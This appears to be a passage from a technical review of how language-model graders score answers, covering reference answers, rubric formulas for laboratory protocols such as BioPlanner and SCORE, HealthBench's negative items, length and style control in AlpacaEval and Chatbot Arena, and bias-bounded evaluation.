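In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 cases with an ordinary prompt, in 6 when it had to solve the problem first, and in 3 when the prompt included a reference answer.

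GPT-4 wrote the reference solution itself, without seeing the answers it was grading, so the reference added no knowledge that GPT-4 lacked. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems, but the wrong answers in the prompt misled it, and it often repeated their mistakes even when it had to work out a solution first. Writing the reference separately protected GPT-4 from this.

Using a grader's own answer as the reference only helps if the grader can do the task. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested graders on 160 business and finance questions and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Experts marked 1,200 answers and counted an answer as wrong if any part of it was wrong. When GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference in pairwise grading, its agreement with the experts was only 0.16 (kappa) on questions it couldn't answer.

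The next table covers only questions that GPT-4o answered correctly, which let Krumdick and colleagues compare its answers with references written by people.

| Reference in the prompt | Agreement with experts (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o, checked by experts | 0.61 |
| Answer to a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

The gap between the top two rows is small enough to be due to chance, so checking the reference probably matters more than who wrote it. A wrong reference was much worse than none. A grader that always followed the wrong references would have rejected nearly every answer and had a kappa near zero, so the graders must sometimes have used their own knowledge instead.

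Unchecked references are often wrong. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the GPT-4 answers that MT-Bench supplies as references for its 40 mathematics and reasoning questions, and found that 15 had a wrong result or invalid reasoning. Good references also take time to produce: professionals spent about an hour writing, cleaning up and verifying each finance question and its answer.

Studies from 2026 support giving graders a reference answer for questions with exact answers. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested graders on questions about a type of solar cell. Two small graders with the reference answer gave the right verdict 88% and 85% of the time. Without it, one grader was still right 85% of the time, but two others were right only 55% and 49% of the time and accepted about half of the wrong answers.

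The benefit of a reference was less clear on language-teaching tasks in *L2-Bench* (2026). The grader that agreed best with people used a reference, but across graders a plain prompt did almost as well. A prompt that combined a reference with step-by-step reasoning did worst.

Graders can make mistakes with units even when they only have to compare an answer with a reference. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) checked 100 verdicts on mathematics answers from each of three graders that had the correct answer. Gemma-2-27B was too lenient, with a false-positive rate of 15%, and GPT-4o was too strict, with a false-negative rate of 10%. All the mistakes the three graders made involved units. These mistakes could matter more in grading procedures than in mathematics, because a grader of procedures has to accept 0.5 litres for 500 millilitres and reject 500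 microlitres.

### Graders that overrule the reference

A grader can also ignore a reference that contradicts what it learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct references for factual questions with wrong ones and told graders to judge answers by the reference alone. Half of the answers matched the replacement and half matched the original. The table shows the graders' accuracy on science questions when the replacement was a random answer of the same type, such as a different person's name.

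| Grader | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B with built-in reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

A grader that rejected every answer would score 50%. The most common failure was rejecting an answer that matched the replacement reference. When the replacement matched the grader's own answer, accuracy barely dropped, so the graders could follow the instructions but didn't when the reference contradicted what they knew.

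Lee and colleagues conclude that all the graders were vulnerable, but GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. Larger models weren't consistently better. Built-in reasoning seems to have helped Qwen3-30B a great deal, but asking for step-by-step reasoning in the prompt didn't solve the problem.

Random replacements are often absurd, and GPT-4o did better (77.1%) when they were plausible. The conflict in a laboratory would usually be milder still. For example, a reference might give an unusual temperature because the laboratory uses an unusual enzyme, and a grader that applies the standard temperature might mark down an answer that follows the reference. Explaining any unusual value in the reference could help, though Lee and colleagues' results suggest that extra instructions alone may not be enough.

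### More than one correct procedure

The main difficulty with reference procedures is that more than one procedure may work. Suppose the reference for checking how long a Linux computer has been running uses "uptime -p". An answer that uses "cat /proc/uptime" looks quite different but gives the same information, measured in seconds. An answer that uses "uptime -V" differs from the reference by a single letter but prints the program's version number instead. A grader that rewards similarity to the reference would score the second answer higher.

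An evaluator can tell the grader to accept any method that achieves the goal, but the grader then needs enough knowledge to judge whether an unfamiliar method works. The reference was supposed to replace that knowledge.

Another solution is to write several references, grade the answer against each one separately and keep the highest score. The references shouldn't be merged into one list, because steps from two correct procedures may not work together. Each extra reference also gives the grader another chance to pass a wrong answer. If a grader wrongly passes 5% of failing answers against any one reference, and its mistakes are independent across references, it will pass about 19% of failing answers when there are four references.

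Acceptable ranges allow for smaller differences, but values often depend on one another. A cake might bake properly in 40 minutes at 160 °C or in 25 minutes at 190 °C. Separate ranges of 160–190 °C and 25–40 minutes would also accept 25 minutes at 160 °C, which could leave the cake raw. The rubric should list the combinations that work, or give a ratio when the ratio matters, such as two tablespoons of cornstarch per cup.

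### Turning a protocol into pseudocode

Two methods compare the actions in a protocol instead of its prose. O'Donoghue, Shtedritski and colleagues (2023), in *BioPlanner*, turned 100 biology protocols into pseudocode, a simplified form of computer code meant for people to read. The method has four stages:

1. GPT-4 reads a protocol and defines the functions needed to carry it out, such as "mix" or "incubate".
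2. GPT-4 rewrites the protocol as a sequence of calls to those functions, with quantities and times as arguments. A program looks for faults such as undefined functions and missing units, and a scientist corrects the result.
3. The model under test sees the title, a short description and the list of functions, and writes its own sequence.
4. A program compares the two sequences.

The scientist changed nothing in 59 of the 100 protocols and edited more than three lines in 17. The most common error was a number without a unit.

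To score the order of the steps, the program counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, then divides by the number of calls in the correct sequence. If the correct sequence for a cake is grease the tin, mix the batter, pour and bake, mixing the batter before greasing the tin requires two changes and gives an error of 0.5, although the cake will be fine. Leaving out the baking requires one change and gives an error of 0.25. Baking at 80 °C instead of 180 °C gives an error of 0, because the functions and their order are the same.

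Separate measures cover the arguments, but they compare the values as text. One uses a language model to convert each value into a vector, then measures how similar the vectors are. "80 °C" and "180 °C" may score as very similar on such a measure.

When the functions were listed in random order, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose about equally well, and about 92% of the functions they used were correct. GPT-4 had the better (lower) average distance, 0.72 against 0.95 for GPT-3.5, though its result varied widely between runs. When the functions were listed in their original order, GPT-4's distance fell to 0.40, probably because the list revealed the sequence.

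The list of functions makes automatic comparison possible, but it also reveals which steps the protocol needs. A model that would otherwise have omitted the cornstarch might include it after seeing a function for adding starch. BioPlanner therefore tests planning better than it tests recall, and its scores could overstate what a model can do unaided.

O'Donoghue and colleagues also asked GPT-4 whether the correct sequence or a generated one better matched the description. It chose the generated one 36% to 44% of the time. They note that many of the generated protocols may have been correct, so this doesn't prove that GPT-4 was a poor grader. They also carried out one generated protocol successfully in the laboratory. That result is encouraging, but it can't show whether higher scores predict laboratory success.

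### SCORE, step by step

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism*, introduced a method called SCORE. They used it to train a protocol-writing model, Thoth, and to evaluate it. The model has to write an outline with one action per step, along with the objects and parameters, and then the same steps in ordinary prose. The score is a product:

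SCORE = format × consistency × step scale × step semantics

Format is 1 if the output has the required parts in the right order and 0 otherwise. Consistency is 1 if the prose has the same steps as the outline and covers at least 95% of each step's content, and 0 otherwise.

Step scale compares the number of steps with the reference. If the difference is d,

step scale = cos(πd / 2M) / g when d < M, and 0 otherwise.

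M is 60% of the number of steps in the reference, rounded down, with a minimum of 1. The divisor g is 1 unless the steps average more than 30 words, in which case it lowers the score.

Step semantics is

Order + the average of m × (Obj + ½ Par) over all matched steps.

Order is 1 if the two sequences of actions are identical, or if one can be turned into the other just by leaving actions out. Otherwise it is 0. The program then matches steps that have the same action, working from first to last. For each match, Obj is the number of objects the two steps share divided by the number of different objects in either. Par does the same for fragments of words in the parameters, and counts only if Obj is at least 0.5. If step i matches step j in a reference of D steps, the position factor is

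m = max(0, 1 − (|i − j| / D)^1.5).

The highest possible total is 2.5. Here is how four versions of the cake flour recipe would score if the reference's actions are measure, remove, add and sift, and all other details match.

| Recipe | Works? | SCORE | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | Yes | 2.50 | 100% |
| Twelve tablespoons of cornstarch instead of two | No | At least 2.38 | At least 95% |
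| No cornstarch | No | 1.72 | 69% |
| Put two tablespoons of cornstarch in the cup, fill it up with flour, sift | Yes | 0.81 | 32% |

The last recipe produces the same mixture as the reference but scores lowest, because it adds the cornstarch first and loses the whole point for order. The wrong quantity lowers the score very little, because a parameter has half the weight of an object and the program averages it with three correct steps. Omitting the cornstarch doesn't affect the order score. Sun and colleagues argue that omissions are acceptable because researchers sometimes skip steps, whereas a wrong order makes a protocol invalid, but each claim is true of only some steps.

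SCORE can also penalise useful advice. Adding one step, such as testing a cake with a skewer, to a four-step recipe would lower the score by 29%.

The two methods treat the surface of an answer in similar ways:

| Feature of the answer | BioPlanner | SCORE |
|---|---|---|
| Tone, fluency and headings | No effect | No effect once the format is right |
| Extra words in a step | No effect | Penalty above an average of 30 words |
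| Extra steps | Raise the distance | Lower the step scale |
| Harmless change of order | Raises the distance | Usually removes the point for order |
| Wrong value in the right step | Lowers text similarity | Lowers word overlap, at half weight |

Both methods require the answer to be in a strict form. To use either on ordinary prose, an evaluator would need a language model to convert it, and the model might silently correct a mistake or drop an important warning.

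Sun and colleagues tested many models on about 600 tasks from 400 protocols. The table gives some results on measures from SCORE, as percentages.

| Model | Right number of steps | Exact sequence of actions | Match of objects and parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoth | 53.0 | 25.5 | 46.6 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 44.0 | 24.0 | 40.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 34.6 | 21.8 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3 | 11.2 | 28.9 |
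| GPT-5 | 18.8 | 11.4 | 27.8 |

GPT-5 did no better than Qwen3-8B, the small model Sun and colleagues used to build Thoth. They say reasoning models often wrote overly complex protocols. That may explain GPT-5's result, but a correct protocol that splits the work into more steps would also score badly.

Thoth leads partly because it was trained on the measure used to test it, so comparing it with a differently trained version is more informative. When Sun and colleagues rewarded textual similarity instead, the model's output matched the references' wording slightly better (45.5 against 43.6 on BLEU), but its score for matching their order of steps fell from 73.3 to 52.4. Copying the wording of good protocols evidently doesn't ensure that the steps are in the right order.

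### Writing items, penalties and caps

Rubric items can allow different methods more easily than these formulas can, because each item can describe what a step must achieve. The item "Replaces about an eighth of the flour with cornstarch" would give credit to both working cake flour recipes. The item also has to include the quantity, so that a wrong one doesn't earn the point.

Grading each item in a separate request keeps the grader's verdict on one item from influencing the next. But the grader still sees the whole answer, and RAND's tests showed that splitting up the criteria doesn't guarantee better accuracy. Separate grading also takes many more requests. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the AI summaries in Google's search results, used 41,180 requests to grade 3,474 answers to health questions.

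Ordinary rubric items can't penalise an extra instruction that ruins a procedure. Negative items do this by subtracting points if the answer contains a named error. A cap instead limits the total, so a procedure with a fatal error and an additive score of T gets the smaller of T and the cap, C. The fatal-error rule described earlier is a cap of zero.

In this example, a fatal error either costs four points or limits the total to three.

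| Procedure | Additive score | With the penalty | With the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, works | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Long, has a fatal error | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Longer, has a fatal error | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Weak, has a fatal error | 2 | −2 | 2 |

The penalty puts the 9-point procedure below the one that works, but one more item would tie them. With a cap, extra material can't raise the score above the limit. Setting the cap above zero also preserves differences between weak models that a cap of zero would hide.

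A false alarm about a fatal error takes seven points from a perfect procedure under the cap, compared with four under the penalty. An evaluator could apply the cap only if the grader reports the error in two separate requests. If the grader detects 60% of fatal errors and raises false alarms on 10% of working procedures, and its mistakes are independent, this reduces false alarms to 1% but detection to 36%. Sending disagreements to an expert would avoid most of that drop in detection.

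An evaluator can find bad rubric items with little effort by grading the reference procedure, as *L2-Bench* did with its expert answers. If the reference fails an item, either the item or the grader is wrong. To find items that are too narrow, the evaluator also needs to grade a working procedure that uses a different method.

### Negative points in HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, grades answers in medical conversations and is the best-known test to use negative items. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each item has a positive or negative point value and a record of whether the answer met it. The values run from −10 to +10. Of the items that *Does the Citation Matter?* used, 28,962 described content an answer should include and 12,218 (about 30%) described content it should avoid. Half of the answers had 12 items or fewer, and some had as many as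 48.

OpenAI provides 60,896 verdicts from physicians so that others can check their own graders. Each verdict records whether an answer met one of 34 general items that many conversations share. An evaluator can use the verdicts to test whether a grader recognises a dangerous statement, but not whether −10 is the right penalty for it. Validating the weights requires experts to rank whole answers. The evaluator can then check whether including the negative items brings the scores closer to that ranking.

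The physicians also disagreed with one another. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) tried to trace the disagreement to particular physicians and items, but 81.8% of the variation remained unexplained. No physician judged the same case twice, so some of that variation may come from individual physicians judging inconsistently. An experiment can sometimes settle a dispute about whether an error in a procedure is fatal.

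*GAPS* (2025), a later medical test, criticises HealthBench because people chose its items and weights without clearly explaining why one item matters more than another. GAPS instead generates positive and negative items automatically from clinical guidelines, which makes each item easier to justify. Established laboratory protocols could be used in the same way. But guidelines mostly describe what to do, so a rubric based on them may miss mistakes that nobody thought to warn against.

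### Errors that no item covers

Suppose a rubric's negative items cover 70% of the fatal errors that models make, and the grader detects 90% of those. The grader will catch 63% of all fatal errors. Adding an open question, such as "Does anything else in this procedure make it fail?", would raise this to 78% if it caught half of the errors that no item covers. But the open question depends on the grader's own knowledge and is more likely than the rubric items to raise false alarms.

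A rubric that checks each item separately can miss errors in how steps relate to each other. For example, a recipe might double the flour to two cups but leave the cornstarch at two tablespoons. It would pass one item for stating the amount of flour and another for adding two tablespoons of cornstarch, even though the mixture is wrong. The rubric can also miss steps that are in the wrong order. It needs items that compare steps, such as one that checks whether the quantities are in proportion.

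Graders may also apply a strict item loosely. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) had models grade real students' mathematics. No model gave exactly the expert's mark on more than 38% of answers, and even the best differed by two or more points on 26%. Where models and experts differed most, they most often disagreed about how serious an error was. The models often gave partial credit for work that followed a mistake, while the human graders kept to the rubric. A grader of procedures might similarly reward a well-described step that can't work because of an earlier error.

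An evaluator can estimate how much a rubric misses by asking an expert who hasn't read it to plant fatal errors in working procedures. If the score hardly changes, the evaluator can check the individual items to see whether the rubric lacked one for the error or the grader misapplied one. The evaluator should then test any new items on a fresh set of errors, because a rubric will do well on errors its author has already seen.

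## Length control and rewriting answers before grading

An evaluator can also try to remove the effects of length and style by adjusting the scores afterwards or by changing the answers before the grader reads them. Both work best when the extra words carry no content, but the extra words in procedures often do.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval automatically tests chat models on 805 instructions. The grader, GPT-4 Turbo, compares each answer with one from a baseline model (also GPT-4 Turbo) and returns the probability that the new answer is better. A model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. Developers could raise the win rate just by making the model write more.

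Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what the win rate would be if the two models' answers had the same length. (The lead author is not the Dubois of *Skewed Score*.) They fitted a logistic regression, which turns a sum of terms into a probability:

P(win) = logistic(model + length + instruction), where logistic(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The terms are:

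- **Model:** θₘ − θ_b, the difference in general strength between the model and the baseline.
- **Length:** φ × tanh((lₘ − l_b) / s), where lₘ and l_b are the lengths of the two answers, s is the standard deviation of the difference, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function levels off, so a huge difference in length counts for little more than a large one.
- **Instruction:** (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ, where γₓ is the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline and the ψ values allow it to affect the two models differently.

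After fitting the regression, they set the length term to zero and averaged the remaining probabilities over all the instructions.

Suppose the model term is 0.2, the instruction term is 0 and φ is 0.4. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.4 × 0.76 ≈ 0.3. Its chance of winning is logistic(0.2 + 0.3), or 62%. Without the length term it is logistic(0.2), or 55%.

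To test the method, Dubois and colleagues asked models to answer as concisely as possible or in as much detail as possible. The table shows how much these instructions changed the win rates.

| Model | Raw, concise to detailed | Length-controlled, concise to detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |
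| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% to 12.8% | 15.8% to 22.0% |
| Alpaca-7B | 2.0% to 2.9% | 4.5% to 6.8% |

The correction worked very well for Mixtral and GPT-4 Turbo, but Claude 2.1 could still gain 12 points by writing more, down from 15. The gap in points grew for the two weakest models. Some of the remaining gap may be fair, since a model that gives more detail may also include more useful content.

Dubois and colleagues also compared their ranking of 38 models with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. The correlation between the rankings rose from 0.94 to 0.98 after the length correction, with a p-value of 0.07, so the improvement could be due to chance. Voters can favour long answers too, so a closer match with their votes doesn't show that the corrected ranking depends only on content.

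Length control also created a new way to cheat. A developer could cut a model's bad answers to a few characters and leave the good ones at full length. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and predict a high win rate at equal length. GPT-4 answers altered this way had a raw win rate of 3.7% but a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%. A test of procedures could have the same problem without any cheating, because a model that gives up early on tasks it can't do will produce short, bad answers.

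### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, applied the same idea to human votes in August 2024. Its ranking comes from a Bradley–Terry model, a logistic regression that gives each model a strength and predicts the winner from the difference. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for length and for the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. They divided the difference in length by the total length of both answers, so 20 tokens against 40 counts for much more than 500 against 520. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

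Length had the largest effect on votes, and markdown mattered much less. With style control, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose in the ranking and GPT-4o mini fell below most of the leading models.

The method is still in use and has been extended. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) extended it to emojis and emotional tone. In May 2026, Arena added a term for voters' preference for the answer on the left in one kind of comparison, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, its published ranking code, includes a style-control example that others can adapt. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes style control for a rival leaderboard. Researchers have also used length-controlled AlpacaEval to compare ways of training models on preferences, as in *RainbowPO* (2024).

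In August 2025, Arena made the ranking without style control the default for models that search the web, because style affected votes on those models differently. An evaluator should be just as cautious about assuming that a length effect measured on chat answers also holds for laboratory protocols.

### When a procedure needs the extra length

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang warn that length and real quality may rise together, and their method can't separate the two. When applied to procedures, the method could remove credit for necessary steps.

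Suppose a grader has no length bias and compares 100 of a model's procedures with a baseline's. Fifty are as long as the baseline's and equally good, so they win half the time. The other fifty are longer because they include a step the baseline left out, and they win 80% of the time. The raw win rate is 65%. If all the tasks are equally difficult, the regression attributes the whole difference between the two groups to length. Setting the length term to zero gives a win rate of 50%, so the model gets no credit for including the steps the baseline left out.

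To adjust for length fairly, an evaluator first has to measure correct content. Experts could count the necessary steps that each answer gets right and record any fatal errors. The regression then becomes

P(win) = logistic(model + content + length + instruction),

and the evaluator sets only the length term to zero. That term now estimates the effect of extra words among answers with the same correct content.

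The content marks shouldn't come from the grader under test, because its marks may already include a reward for length. The data also need some long procedures with missing steps and some short, complete ones. In the example above, length and content always rise together, so adding a content term wouldn't help. Matched pairs that differ only in length solve this. Random mistakes in the experts' marks are harder to avoid. They leave part of the credit for content in the length term, so the correction still removes too much.

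### Adjusting pointwise scores

A pointwise score has no baseline answer to supply an equal length, so the evaluator has to choose a standard length, w₀. A simple adjustment is

adjusted score = score − b × log₂(words / w₀),

where b is the number of points the grader adds each time the length doubles with no change in content. The evaluator can measure b with matched pairs. This gives the correction a size based on the grader's behaviour, unlike BioResearcher's penalty on short steps.

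If b is 0.5 and w₀ is 200 words, an 800-word procedure that scores 8.0 drops to 7.0, and a 100-word procedure that scores 6.0 rises to 6.5. If w₀ is 400 words, the adjusted scores are 7.5 and 7.0. The gap between the two procedures is still 0.5, but the shorter one now meets a pass mark of 7. The evaluator should therefore fix w₀ before seeing any results, perhaps at the length of the reference procedure.

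The formula assumes that the grader treats filler and necessary words alike. The 2026 models that Lukassen and colleagues tested penalised padding, which would make b negative. If such a grader penalises only padding, the formula would raise the scores of long procedures that had lost no points for their length.

Adjusting scores for length also cannot correct for an error that the grader missed. If the grader gives a high score to an 800-word PCR protocol that wrongly separates the strands at 65 °C, taking off one point for length still leaves the score high.

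### Word limits, templates and instructions

Changing the answers or the prompt avoids having to estimate a length effect, but each method has its own risk.

| Method | What it evens out | Main risk for procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Word limit | Length | The model leaves out necessary steps |
| Fixed template | Layout and some of the tone | Blank fields reveal what to include |
| Rewriting in one plain style | Layout, tone and some of the length | The rewriting model changes the content |
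| Instruction to ignore style | Nothing in the answers | The grader disregards it or overcorrects |

The task should state the word limit so that the model can write to that length. Cutting long answers off afterwards removes the last steps, which may be essential. An expert can check that the limit is reasonable by writing a complete procedure within it. Even then, the test partly measures how well a model can condense. When Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to be concise but keep all the necessary information, its length-controlled win rate fell from 50.0% to 41.9%, possibly because it dropped useful content.

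With a fixed template, the model under test fills in the same fields for every step, such as action, material, quantity, conditions and how to check the result. It writes the whole answer itself, so no second model can alter the content. The field for checks also keeps hedges that help the reader. But a blank temperature field prompts the model to give a temperature, much as BioPlanner's list of functions reveals which steps a protocol needs. A template therefore suits comparisons between models better than tests of what a model would write unaided.

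Telling the grader to ignore style is the easiest method, but its effects are the least predictable. CALM's prompt includes an instruction to ignore length, but the 2026 models still penalised padding. EMBER's warning about tone helped Llama-3-70B in pairwise grading but not on trivia answers.

### Rewriting every answer in one style

Rewriting answers before grading can remove differences in layout, fluency and tone at once, but it won't help a grader that misunderstands the content. *RealMath-Eval* rewrote 72 student answers in a standard format, keeping the reasoning the same. The grader's original marks for these answers had all differed from the expert's by at least two points. After the rewrite, the grader was still off by at least two points on 64 of them and matched the expert exactly on only two. The sample included only answers the grader had already misjudged, so the result doesn't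 show how rewriting affects ordinary cases.

For procedures, the main danger is that the rewriting model silently corrects an error. In a PCR protocol, it may change "separate the strands at 65 °C" to the correct 95 °C. It may also turn "a little cornstarch" into "two tablespoons". The grader then credits the original model for details that the rewriting model supplied. The rewriting model can also introduce errors, for example by dropping a required wait or changing microlitres to millilitres.

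Repairs distort the results most for weak models, which have more errors to repair. Suppose the rewriting model repairs 10% of failing procedures and breaks 2% of working ones. If 5% of a model's procedures work before rewriting, about 14% will work afterward, whereas a model that starts at 80% will stay at about 80%.

To measure in advance how often rewriting repairs fatal errors and how often it introduces them, an evaluator can plant fatal errors in working procedures, rewrite both the faulty and original versions, and have an expert check the results. If none of 60 planted errors disappears, the repair rate is probably below 5%. The planted errors should include missing steps and vague instructions as well as wrong values, because a model may repair some kinds more often than others.

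A program can keep the rewriting model from correcting values such as temperatures by replacing each value with a label before the rewrite and restoring it afterwards. For example, "65 °C" could become "VALUE-1". The program can also check that each label appears exactly once and in the original order. The model could still add a missing step, so an expert should still compare a sample of originals and rewrites.

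*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a study of language bias in pairwise grading, used a similar safeguard. GPT-4.1 wrote pairs of answers in a single style, with tags around the part that answered the question. The study checked whether the text outside the tags was identical in both answers and whether it revealed the answer. For a procedure, the tags could mark each action, quantity and condition.

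If the only concern is markdown, a program can delete the asterisks and hash signs without a language model. It should keep the step numbers, because later steps may refer to them. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik recommends standardising the format or telling graders to ignore it, but tested neither.

### Prompts that improve agreement but not length bias

Soumik's main results compare a plain prompt with four alternatives on 400 pairs of MT-Bench answers that people had ranked. The alternatives were showing each pair in both orders, using a rubric, reasoning step by step, and combining all three. If the verdict changed with the order, it counted as a tie.

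With five graders and four alternatives there are 20 comparisons, so one or two could look significant by chance. Soumik used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter standard as the number of comparisons grows. Three gains in agreement with people survive it in his main regression:

- Claude Sonnet 4 with the combined strategy, up 11.5 percentage points
- Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined strategy, up 7.5 points
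- Claude Sonnet 4 with step-by-step reasoning, up 7.3 points

The paper says in some places that only two gains survive. A second statistical test in the paper supports that count, because it gives a weaker result for Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning alone.

Graders that agreed with people more often didn't necessarily have less length bias. The table shows how often each grader agreed with people and its preference for filler on the scale from −1 to +1.

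| Grader | Agreement, plain prompt | Agreement, combined | Filler preference, plain prompt | Filler preference, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | −0.12 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | −0.04 | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | +0.44 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | +0.24 | +0.36 |

Four of the five graders moved towards longer answers, including both graders with significant gains in agreement. The filler scores come from only 50 pairs, so the individual changes are uncertain. The rubric may be partly responsible, because its criteria include completeness and depth of reasoning. But it can't be the only cause, since step-by-step reasoning without the rubric also raised GPT-4o's preference to +0.26.

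A second set of pairs, LLMBar, is closer to the problem of a polished procedure with a fatal error, because one answer in each pair is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0%, a gain that remained significant after correction. Showing the pairs in both orders lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3%, and the combined strategy lowered Llama's from 66.5% to 53.5%.

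The losses come largely from the tie rule, because a tie is always wrong when one answer is clearly better. An evaluator comparing a working procedure with a failing one could still grade the pair in both orders, but should send disagreements to an expert instead of recording a tie.

### Bias-bounded evaluation

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) offers a mathematical guarantee about how far irrelevant changes can move a grader's scores. The method starts with a fixed batch of answers, alters one at random without changing its relevant content, and grades the batch again. Repeating this gives Δ, the typical (root-mean-square) change in score. The method then shrinks all the scores towards a central value and adds a little random noise.

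If M(D) is the final set of scores for the original batch and M(D′) is the set for an altered one, the guarantee is

P(distance between M(D) and M(D′) > τ) ≤ δ.

The evaluator chooses the tolerance, τ, and the allowed failure rate, δ. With τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, at most 1% of random alterations of the tested kind will move the scores by more than half a point.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

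- It covers only the fixed batch of answers and the kinds of alteration tested. It extends to an unknown bias only if that bias has no larger an effect.
- The alterations must leave the relevant content unchanged.
- Δ must be accurate. Feuer and colleagues estimate it from a sample, and warn that if the estimate is too low, the real failure rate could exceed δ.

The paper tests the method with four graders on 500 chat questions. The adjusted scores had a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings. The paper gives τ as 0.5 in most places but 0.05 in its list of settings.

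A high correlation shows that the method kept most of the original ranking, which may itself have been biased. Feuer and colleagues say that the guarantee does not cover accuracy. Shrinking every score towards the same value preserves their order, so if a polished procedure that fails outranked a plain one that works, it will still rank higher unless noise changes the order.

The shrinking can also be severe. In the standard version of the method, τ must be greater than Δ × √(2/δ), which is about 14Δ when δ is 0.01. If reformatting typically changes a score by 0.35 points, the evaluator would have to shrink the scores to a tenth of their range to reach a tolerance of 0.5. A four-point gap between a good procedure and a bad one would become 0.4, and the bias would be as large relative to that gap as before. The guarantee doesn't depend on the noise, because the formula sets a maximum for it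 but no minimum.

The definition also compares batches that differ in a single answer. If a model writes every procedure in a polished style, all its scores may rise together, and a limit on the effect of changing one answer is little help in estimating the total effect. For procedures, the most useful part of the method is measuring Δ, because an evaluator who knows how much reformatting typically changes a score can report that figure next to the results without shrinking the scores.
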